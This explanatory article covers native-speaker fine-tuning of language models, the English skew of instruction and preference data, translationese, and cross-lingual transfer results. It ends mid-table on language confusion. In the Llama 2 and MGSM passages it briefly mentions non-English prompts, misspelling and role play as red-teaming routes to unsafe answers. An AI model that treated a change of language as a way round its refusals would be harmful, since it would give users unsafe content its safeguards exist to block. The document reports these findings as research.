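# Native-speaker fine-tuning of language models trained to follow instructions mainly in English

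## What is native-speaker fine-tuning?

Native-speaker fine-tuning trains a language model to act as an assistant in a particular language, using material from native speakers of that language. These speakers may write requests, write or correct answers, or judge which of several answers is best. It is part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of ordinary text. Most post-training material is in English. For other languages, developers have usually translated that material, generated new material with another model, or relied on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language appears in another.

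### From base model to assistant

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token on an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The result, called a base model, continues text but has no particular tendency to answer a user. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may produce more questions, asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy. A model that has gone through the later stages of training answers that the capital is Paris.

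If the base model has seen little text in the target language, developers can continue its pretraining by training it to predict the next token in ordinary text in that language. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how PLLuM, a project funded by the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs, continued the pretraining of existing base models on about 150 billion tokens to improve their Polish. Continued pretraining can improve a model's grasp of a language, but it does not turn the model into an assistant.

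In instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of a request and a good response and train the model to produce the response when it receives the request. Preference tuning usually follows, and uses people's judgements about which of two or more responses is better. The standard version of this sequence goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. The instruction-tuning set had only about 13,000 prompts.

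Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A native speaker's feel for the language matters in instruction tuning and preference tuning, but plays no part in such a check.

### What instruction tuning makes a model imitate

Call the instruction I and the response Y, a sequence of tokens y₁ to yₙ. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, state the usual loss, the quantity that training reduces:

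L = −log P(Y | I) = −[log P(y₁ | I) + log P(y₂ | I, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | I, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is the negative log-probability of the response tokens given the instruction. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the example response more probable.

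The training loss depends only on how probable the model makes the exact words of the example response, given the instruction. It has no term for truth, courtesy or natural phrasing, so the model learns to imitate whatever the response contains, including its facts, length, layout, word order and the way the writer opens a letter. Developers mask the instruction's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write responses rather than requests.

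A fine-tuned model can imitate details as small as the use of capital letters in Polish e-mails. After a greeting that ends in a comma, Polish starts the next line with a lower-case letter, while English uses a capital. PLLuM's early models alternated between the two. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written e-mail examples were enough to teach the Polish rule and several others. A model would learn mistakes in the examples just as readily.

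Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from these examples beyond their format. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a strong base model already has its knowledge, and instruction tuning mostly teaches it a style of response. Chen and colleagues point out that, if this is true, the flaws of translated examples might not carry over into the finished model. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is partly right for small datasets and light training but wrong for the much heavier post-training of recent models.

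### How comparisons become a training signal

It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Preference tuning exploits this by asking people to choose. The classic method trains a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward r, for a request and a response together. The Bradley–Terry rule connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

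If responses A and B have equal rewards, a judge prefers each with probability 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability that the judge prefers A is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the human comparisons. To gather these quickly, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeler four to nine responses to rank; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They then trained the language model with reinforcement learning. The model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model. Later methods such as direct preference optimization skip the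 separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

People often disagree about which response is better. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rule allows for disagreement because it predicts the probability that one response will be preferred over another, but in its standard form it places everyone's choices on one scale. If the judges come from one community, the scale reflects that community's preferences.

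### Where native speakers can enter

The most basic way native speakers contribute is by writing prompts. OpenAI asked its labelers to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers seldom sent instruction-like requests to the older models. Prompts determine what the model practises, so native speakers can use them to bring in local subjects and the kinds of document that people in their country need. However, the loss skips the prompt tokens, so the model learns how to phrase its answers from the responses, and a natural Polish question paired with an awkward translated answer still trains it to write awkward Polish.

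When native speakers write the responses, the model is trained to produce their own sentences. The largest early effort of this kind was Aya, a year-long project that the research lab Cohere For AI ran with volunteers around the world. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 prompt–response pairs in 65 languages, of which contributors wrote 138,844 from scratch.

Contributors produced the other 65,000 or so pairs by editing machine translations, template-generated examples, and one another's earlier work. They also rated the quality of existing pairs. Editing made responses 25% longer on average, partly because the project encouraged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

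Speakers can also compare responses. PLLuM's annotators rated responses against set criteria, ranked four responses to the same prompt, or held a conversation with the model and picked the most suitable reply as they went. Together they produced more than 40,000 annotated examples. But speakers who compare responses can choose only among those they are shown, so if every response sounds foreign, they can favour the least foreign one but cannot supply the phrase that a native speaker would have used.

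Finally, native speakers can evaluate the finished model, which does not change it but shows developers whether the earlier work succeeded. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) employed five native Norwegian speakers to compare outputs for fluency alone. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, a Basque team (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,890 judgements from about 1,680 people through an arena, where participants enter their own prompts and compare the answers of two anonymous models.

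In this literature, "native" data often means text that someone wrote directly in the language, without proof that it was their first language. Aya recruited fluent speakers, who selected their own languages when they signed up, and 95 of its 130 English contributors were working in a second language. Chen and colleagues nevertheless use Aya's Spanish, Russian and Chinese portions as their native data.

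### Native, translated and synthetic data

Native data consists of instructions, responses or judgements that native speakers produced in their own language. Translated data is text that a person or a machine translated from another language, usually English. Synthetic data is text that a language model generated.

Real datasets do not always fit one label. Pęzik and colleagues call human-written instructions "organic". These made up 49% of PLLuM's training set, but some were adapted from existing open datasets. Another 44% were "converted", which means the team derived them automatically from annotated corpora and similar resources, often with question-and-answer templates. The remaining 7% were synthetic. The Basque team's instructions were both synthetic and translated, because a Llama model generated them in English and another model translated them into Basque. A single pair can also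 mix origins, for instance when an English question is translated and a model writes the answer directly in the target language. It is therefore useful to ask separately where a dataset's instructions and responses came from.

Chen and colleagues note that translated data still represents the culture and knowledge of the source language. A question about American tax forms, for example, is still about American tax forms after a perfect translation into Polish. Translation can also break a task, as when the translator fixes the grammar mistake that the model was supposed to correct.

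Sainz and colleagues checked a small sample of their Basque translations by hand and found that the English instruction "Translate this sentence to English" had become "Itzuli esaldi hau euskarara", which means "Translate this sentence to Basque". The translation was grammatical but changed the task, even though their prompt had told the translating model to preserve the original meaning and intent. Whether such an error harms training depends on the response paired with the instruction. If the response stayed in English, the pair would train the model to answer in the wrong language. If the response changed along with the instruction, the pair would be consistent and would teach a different task. Sainz and colleagues judged that the altered instruction still suited its task as a whole and did not lower overall quality. They rated their translations as generally high in quality, so the example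 illustrates a type of error but doesn't show how often it occurs.

A translation can also be accurate and still read like a translation. Translationese is the wording and structure that mark a text as translated even when the grammar is correct. Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives an example. A translator may render "a silly thing happened" word for word as "en fånig sak hände", where idiomatic Swedish has "något fånigt hände", literally "something silly happened". The word-for-word version is easy to understand, but it follows an English habit of attaching an adjective to a general noun, and such phrases appear more often in translations from English than in original Swedish.

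Some features of translationese come from the act of translating, whatever the source language. Translated texts tend to be simpler and more explicit. Other features are traces of a particular language. The established term for these is interference, which is discussed in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The Swedish example is interference from English. A translation can contain translationese without being poor. Professional translators produce it too, and it can remain in machine translations after a person has edited them. This matters for instruction tuning because the loss does not distinguish between a translated turn of phrase and the content of the answer.

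### Helpfulness, alignment and fluency

Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked for. Ouyang and colleagues measured it mainly through their labelers' preferences, but acknowledged that the labelers had not written most of the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

Alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits what its users and their society want, including whether it respects their values and refuses harmful requests. The InstructGPT work counted helpfulness as one part of alignment, alongside honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness is worth treating separately from alignment because the two can conflict, most clearly when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI's team prioritised helpfulness during training, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The team also acknowledged that the model reflected "the stated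 preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its labelers and researchers.

Fluency is the degree to which a text reads as if a native speaker had written it. Samuel and colleagues define it as independent of factual accuracy, so a fluent answer can be wrong.

These three qualities can vary independently. Pęzik and colleagues reproduce a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4 that is helpful but not fluent. It successfully asks a professor for an appointment, but opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which is not idiomatic in Polish. In the Basque arena, where participants voted on content and language separately, the team's largest model roughly matched GPT-4o on language but trailed it on content.

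Safety scores can mislead in a similar way. On a set of Basque safety prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no Basque adaptation gave unsafe responses 8% of the time, compared with 24% for a version that Sainz and colleagues had adapted to Basque. They attribute the lower rate to the unadapted model's poor comprehension of Basque, which made its replies inconsistent but safe.

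## Why has instruction tuning been done mainly in English?

Most instruction data is in English because the companies that first collected it worked in English, hired English speakers and used data from English-speaking customers. Other developers then copied, translated or extended the English datasets and measured their progress with English tests. Each English dataset made the next one cheaper to produce, while developers working in other languages often had almost no existing data to build on.

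### English shares from InstructGPT to Llama 3

OpenAI ran a language classifier on the roughly 110,000 prompts behind InstructGPT, and it labeled about 96% of them as English. Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or higher, because the classifier made mistakes. All other languages combined therefore had about 4,400 prompts by the classifier's count, or at most about 1,100 by the higher estimate. The team found at least 20 other languages in the data, including Spanish and Tibetan.

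Meta's Llama 2 chat model had a similar imbalance. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its initial version "predominantly concentrated on English-language data", and its performance in other languages "remains fragile". The base model's pretraining text was 89.7% English. German, the next largest language Meta could identify, made up 0.17%. Meta's safety guidelines for annotators listed non-English languages, along with misspelling and role play, among the ways they could try to provoke an unsafe answer.

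Llama 3 came with a much fuller account. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes multilingual instruction data for German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. This data made up 3.01% of the instruction-tuning examples and 5.19% of the human preference comparisons. General English made up 52.66% and 81.99%, and most of the remainder was code, reasoning and exam-style questions. Meta also broke down the multilingual instruction data by source:

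| Source of Llama 3's multilingual instruction data | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing language-processing datasets, mostly rewritten as dialogue | 44.2% |
| Translated reasoning problems | 34.6% |
| Model responses to annotators' prompts | 18.8% |
| Human annotation by linguists and native speakers | 2.4% |

If both sets of percentages count examples, multilingual human annotation made up about 0.07% of all the instruction-tuning data (2.4% of 3.01%). Annotators also wrote the prompts for the 18.8%, but a model generated the responses. Meta typically generated 10 to 30 candidate responses per prompt and used a reward model to select the best. These examples therefore trained the new model on the phrasing of an earlier version.

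Meta tried to limit the influence of English. It generally avoided machine-translated data to prevent translationese and cultural bias, and to keep the model from seeing only tasks rooted in an English-speaking context. It made an exception for mathematics, where the language is simple and the translations had few problems. It also took a copy of the partly trained base model and continued its pretraining on a 90% multilingual mix. Annotators in other languages used this version until the main pretraining run was complete, which gave them better responses to judge.

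Public datasets are also skewed towards English. *Improving Multilingual Instruction Finetuning via Linguistically Natural and Diverse Datasets* (Indurthi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states that 73% of common instruction datasets cater primarily to English, citing Longpre and colleagues (2023). This figure is a rough indication, because the paper gives no breakdown and the figure counts datasets rather than examples, so a set of 1,000 pairs counts as much as a set of a million.

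Other audits also found a skew towards English, though they don't confirm the exact number. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) found language representation "heavily skewed to English and Western European Languages". *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found that two open post-training datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk, were almost exclusively English, with SmolTalk at 99.3%. Chinese is the main exception. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of 103 instruction datasets, found that Chinese and English sets attracted the most attention.

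English often has the largest share of the instruction data even when a developer sets out to serve another language. The Arabic-centred model in *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) was tuned on 6 million English instruction-response pairs and 4 million Arabic ones. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes instruction tuning focused on Catalan, Spanish and English. English still had the largest share "by a significant margin", despite what the report calls thorough efforts to collect data in the other languages.

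### Who wrote the first examples

OpenAI's labelers were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues generally told them to skip examples they lacked the expertise to judge, though labelers sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. A prompt in Hungarian was therefore rare, and the labeler who received it probably could not read it.

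The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, who were not representative of the world's population. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, and the team said this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. Customers' prompts then helped to train the next model. People who got poor answers in their own language probably had less reason to keep writing in it, so the next round of data would have contained fewer of their prompts.

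The pattern extends well beyond OpenAI. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single organisation usually assembles an instruction dataset, so the geographic distribution of the data resembles that of model developers, over half of whom come from the United States or China. A dataset can also include a language with little involvement from its speakers. For countries in the Global South, *The Data Provenance Initiative* found that the text and dialect almost always came from North American or European creators and websites, though its team warned that this is hard to measure precisely.

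Even within English, American English dominates. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted words that have distinct American and British forms in 21 public post-training datasets. The American form's share of occurrences ranged from 65% in Dolly, a dataset from the software company Databricks, to 90% in WizardLM's dataset.

### Why later developers stayed with English

A language model can expand a small set of English examples into a very large one. Stanford researchers started their Alpaca dataset with 175 human-written English instructions. They repeatedly showed a few of these to an OpenAI model, asked it for new ones, and discarded any that were too similar to those they already had. This produced 52,000 instructions. Other teams could then reuse the dataset, add to it or translate it, all for far less than it would cost to hire writers.

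Alpaca's method soon became common. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led team that wanted to depend as little as possible on other companies' models, but found that most large instruction datasets came from ChatGPT or the Llama family. The team released two versions of its assistant, one trained with synthetic data and one for which it had tried to avoid such data. Meta reported that most of Llama 3's post-training data was model-generated.

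Synthetic data favours English because the models that generate it are strongest in English. GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, was trained on text that was 92.65% English and 0.01% Hindi (*All Languages Matter*, 2023). Recent developers seldom publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) by having each open base model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each. English made up 92% of the output for Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3, compared with 43% of a sample from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

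Takase and Honda tested the method on Llama 2, whose language shares Meta had published. The rank correlation between the estimated and published shares was about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This is good evidence that the method puts languages in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence that its exact percentages are right.

The tests developers used gave them little reason to tune models in other languages. Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Okapi*, a project to build assistants in 26 languages, that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, then relied on tests that existed only in English. A team could therefore improve its model's Telugu without rising in the ranking. Translated tests only partly fix this. Takase and Honda argue that scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions depend mainly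 on the total amount of training, most of which is in English, so developers who care about those scores have limited incentive to add other languages.

Some researchers also hoped that English training would be enough. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 replied with more story prompts. The team found this encouraging because it would be "prohibitively expensive" to have people supervise a model on every task. But they had picked the prompt to illustrate the behaviour and had not measured how often such requests succeeded. They also noticed that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The example showed that some transfer was possible, but not that English data could replace data in other languages.

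Cost per speaker also favored English. Lai and colleagues list 1,452 million first- and second-language speakers of English and 6 million of Danish. If 13,000 examples cost the same to write in either language, the Danish set costs about 240 times as much for each person it could serve. But speaker numbers don't explain the whole pattern. Bengali has 272 million speakers and French 274 million, yet in the same table French has about 50 times as much text in Common Crawl. The amount of text online also matters, and the number of paying customers probably does too.

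### How translation became the default

Translation let developers keep the English datasets and still claim to cover other languages. For Okapi, Lai and colleagues began with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, added 30 new examples to its original 175, and generated another 106,000 instructions in English. They then had ChatGPT translate all 158,000, with their responses, into each of 26 languages, instructing it to use wording natural to native speakers and leave program code unchanged.

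Lai and colleagues could have translated only the instructions and asked ChatGPT to answer them in each language, as the earlier Bactrian-X project had done. They decided against this because they expected ChatGPT to make more factual and reasoning errors outside English. They also wanted the same content in every language so that they could compare results. These reasons were sensible, but the decision meant that every response Okapi's models learned to imitate in instruction tuning was a translation.

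Okapi also relied on English for its preference data. For each language, the team had its partly trained model write four responses to each of 42,000 instructions. ChatGPT translated the instructions and responses into English, then ranked the English versions of the responses for correctness, coherence and naturalness. This could catch a wrong answer but was much less likely to catch an awkward phrase in Kannada, because a good translator may turn awkward Kannada into smooth English. Lai and colleagues called the training "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the usual name for the method, although ChatGPT supplied the rankings.

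Finally, ChatGPT translated three English multiple-choice tests so that the team could evaluate the models. These were the results for models built on BLOOM, a multilingual base model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Languages | Base model | After instruction and preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | High-resource | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| ARC (school science) | Low-resource | 25.1% | 25.6% |
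| HellaSwag (common sense) | High-resource | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Low-resource | 30.3% | 32.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | High-resource | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | Low-resource | 26.7% | 26.1% |

Lai and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. The gains were modest, and they were smaller for low-resource languages on both tests where scores improved. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so readers can learn little about the training's effect from the ARC and MMLU results for languages such as Tamil and Nepali. The experiment also could not show whether a native speaker would have found the answers natural or useful, because the training data, rankings and tests all relied on English.

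Translation was nonetheless cheap and easy to repeat, and translated data soon outnumbered everything else. Indurthi and colleagues counted about 2.6 million translated pairs in Telugu alone in the Aya Collection, a larger companion to the volunteer-written Aya Dataset. When they trained models on translated data together with Aya's human-written examples, those examples made up less than 0.1% of the total.

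A single wrong word can spoil a translated example. In a Telugu response in the Aya Collection, translated from Dolly, the translation system chose a word that belongs in a different context. English does not make this distinction, so the source text would not have indicated the right word. A Telugu speaker would spot the error at once, but the Lucie team found that many non-English datasets are automatic translations "with little to no quality control".

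Some languages had hardly any instruction data of their own to use. *BYOL* (2026) identified no large human-curated instruction dataset specifically for Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, or for Māori. The Aya Dataset had 688 Chichewa examples. *BYOL* therefore machine-translated English examples from SmolTalk2, the successor to SmolTalk, along with Aya examples from five high-resource languages.

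A dataset's overall description can hide such differences between its languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) argues that auditors should assess each language in a dataset separately. A dataset described as professionally adapted by native speakers may include a language that its makers added later by machine translation, with one person checking the result.

### How large the gap is now

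In May 2026, Takase and Honda published results for four open models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated from English. They gave each model six worked examples before each question. The table averages their scores for six high-resource languages (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish) and three lower-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). It omits Thai, which falls between the two groups.

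| Model | English | High-resource average | Lower-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 87.2 | 75.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.6 | 85.9 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 84.3 | 84.0 |

Every model did best in English, but the gap for lower-resource languages narrowed quickly. From Qwen 2.5 to a Qwen 3 model of the same size, the score rose from 58.0 to 84.0 in Telugu and from 56.8 to 74.4 in Swahili. Gemma 3 did about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. The newest of these models date from 2025 and are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the table shows that the gap was narrowing but not how large it is in the best systems today.

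Small differences in these scores mean little. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The test itself may also explain part of the narrowing. Once a model gets 96% in English, it has almost no room to improve there, so other languages will catch up on this test even if they remain behind on harder work.

Some of the remaining gap seems to come from difficulty reasoning in the language rather than understanding the question. When Takase and Honda's worked examples led Qwen 3 to reason in English, its score rose from 77.6 to 87.2 on Japanese problems and from 74.4 to 79.2 on Swahili ones. This helps a user who wants only the number, but a pupil who needs the solution explained in Swahili still depends on how well the model can reason and write in Swahili.

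MGSM checks only whether the final number is right. A model could get a perfect score and still write stilted sentences, use the wrong form of address, give advice that makes sense only in the United States, or grant harmful requests in Bengali that it refuses in English.

Tests made for one country can produce a very different ranking. Takase and Honda compared the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5 with Sarashina 2.2, a 3-billion-parameter assistant whose pretraining included much more Japanese. Qwen scored higher on the Japanese mathematics problems, by 82.4 to 60.4. But Sarashina scored higher on two sets of questions about Japan, by 52.0 to 35.4 and 68.2 to 48.4, and slightly lower on a third.

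Across a wider group of models, scores on the translated tests rose with total training computation, while scores on the Japanese cultural tests rose with the computation used to train on Japanese text. These are correlations with a good deal of scatter, since the models came from different developers and varied in many other ways. If the pattern holds, English-centred models will keep improving at mathematics in Japanese as they grow, but their knowledge of Japan will improve only as fast as developers add Japanese text.

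## How far does English training carry over to other languages?

English instruction tuning carries over well to languages the base model already handles well, and less well to others. In several experiments, models tuned on a single language followed instructions in languages absent from their tuning data, and adding a few dozen examples in other languages improved them further. These results are the best argument that developers need little or no native instruction data. However, most of these experiments compared English examples with translations, not with examples written by native speakers.

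### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument began with an English experiment. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on only 1,000 examples, without preference tuning. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

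Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model has been trained on forum answers, advertisements, exam papers and much else, and tuning steers it towards the kind of text that answers a request. If the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for this tuning.

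The hypothesis implies that English examples should be able to teach a model to follow instructions in other languages. A base model pretrained on a lot of Finnish text already has the grammar, the vocabulary and many of the facts. It still has to learn to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions, and that behavior is much the same in Finnish as in English. This can work only if pretraining has taught the model the language and the model learns the behavior separately from the English words of the examples.

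The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are loose. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are not precisely defined, and that supporters cite quite different evidence. Some emphasise how few examples a model needs, others how few parameters have to change, and others that developers can adapt a model without training it.

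The results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of mathematics examples changed a model's style, but its accuracy kept rising as they added more examples. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes were enough for safety and reducing toxic language, but left a gap in performance on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness.

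The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for the manner of an answer, where a native speaker can also help most. If manner is easy to teach, a developer may need only a few native examples. PLLuM's models, for instance, learned the Polish conventions from fewer than 100 e-mails. But the same reasoning suggests that a model will also easily pick up an English manner from English examples.

### Forty examples in eleven languages

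In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They combined LIMA's 1,000 examples with 3,640 from OpenAssistant, an open collection of assistant conversations. They then used Google Translate to translate the requests and responses into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. This gave them the same training set in 12 languages, including English.

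They first tuned 12 models, one in each language, and tested every model in all 12. A larger PaLM 2 model judged each answer against one from the model tuned entirely in the test language. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a score of 50% meant parity with a model tuned on thousands of examples in that language. Every model showed some transfer. The Hindi-tuned model had the lowest average, yet it scored above 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages. The English-tuned model had the highest average, and the Italian and Spanish ones also did consistently well.

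The team then replaced 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples in the other languages. Each language got three or four, and scores in those languages rose substantially. A model trained on an equal mix of all 12 languages matched or beat the single-language model in 8 of them, with a twelfth as many examples in each.

Languages outside the tuning set also benefited. In a second version of the experiment, Shaham and colleagues used only Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili alongside English. Scores rose in the other six languages, again with only 1% of the data spread across languages. Transfer to new languages improved as the team went from one tuning language to about four, then levelled off.

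The team found no clear sign among seven Slavic languages that related languages help each other most. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, yet the Slovak-tuned model did worse in Czech than models tuned in the other Slavic languages. The amount of pretraining text in a language was also only weakly correlated (0.22) with how well tuning in that language transferred to others.

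This is strong evidence that a capable multilingual model needs few examples to start following instructions in a new language. It is weaker evidence about native data, because both models in each comparison had learned from machine translations and were tested on machine-translated prompts. Parity meant matching a model tuned on about 4,600 translated examples, and a model tuned on native examples might have performed better.

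Two native speakers rated 50 answers in each of English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew as excellent, pass or fail, and the results were similar to or better than LIMA's in English. But they rated overall quality, so an answer could pass despite some foreign phrasing.

### Weaker models and less familiar languages

English tuning carried over less well in an experiment with smaller open models. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, machine-translated a cleaned version of Alpaca into eight languages. They tuned base models from five families, some by updating every parameter and others by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters. Native speakers translated 50 test prompts. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 3, for a maximum total of 150, except that answers in the wrong language scored zero.

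Chen, Ji and colleagues found that models tuned only in English did reasonably well in Spanish and French but very poorly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The main exception was BLOOM, a multilingual model, which was not far behind in Chinese when they updated all its parameters. They also tried a random sample of the translated data, no larger than the English set but spread across the languages. Training on this sample took the same amount of compute and gave much more reliable results. They concluded that a developer with a small budget should use a little data in many languages, even if it is machine-translated, rather than a full English set.

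OpenGPT-X, a project to build a European language model, studied languages closer to English. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) worked in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text was only about 42% English, and from the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The team trained 45 variants, according to the Lamarr Institute's summary, *Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*.

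One of their datasets, Lima-X, was LIMA translated by the commercial system DeepL. The other, Bactrian-X, had about 64,000 translated instructions per language, with responses written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the finished models from 1 to 10 on 80 two-part questions in each language.

Weber and colleagues found that models tuned on all five languages beat those tuned on one by as much as 0.99 points, which they report as 9.9%, but the five-language sets had five times as many examples. When they spread the original number of examples across the five languages, Mixtral still improved in most cases, while the 7B model improved with the small datasets and got worse with the large one. English-only tuning worked well for the 7B model, which they attribute to the large share of English in its pretraining.

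They also describe the 7B model as a counterexample to the superficial alignment hypothesis, because it did better with Bactrian-X than with the small, carefully chosen Lima-X. That conclusion goes a little too far, because Bactrian-X still did better when the team cut it to the size of Lima-X. The difference therefore came partly from the kind of data, not just the amount. Mixtral did well with both small sets, and the team suggests that the hypothesis holds better for larger models.

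Human judges confirmed one of the comparisons, preferring the five-language model's response to the German-only model's in 62.8% of 242 German cases. However, the judges agreed with each other on only 56% of first answers, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs on 39%, so small differences in GPT-4's scores are weak evidence.

More recent work on narrower tasks points the same way. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) carried out 220 training runs on translated data, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics and API calling, in which a model has to produce a correct command for another program. Adding one language to the English data raised median accuracy in that language by 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in API calling. It also raised accuracy in languages that were not in the training data, by 1.6 and 3.4 points,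 and even in English, by 3.4 and 0.9. Each added language came with a full set of examples, so part of the gain may come from training on more data. Gains were limited for lower-resource languages that differ greatly from those in the training data.

Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models on generated puzzles whose answers a program could check. This table shows the average gain in percentage points on new puzzles of the same kinds:

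| Test language | After training in English | After training in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 |

English training produced most of the available gain in French but only a little over half of it in Swahili. The models in this comparison were rewarded for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the puzzle. When Dobler and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt, accuracy in the training languages averaged 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. These results measure skill at puzzles, not how natural the models' Swahili was.

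### Answering in the wrong language

A model can understand a question in Korean, work out a good answer and then give it in English. OpenAI's team had seen InstructGPT do this. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured how often it happens, using prompts in 15 languages. A response passed only if every line was in the user's language. These are the average pass rates for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese:

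| Model | Base model | After tuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

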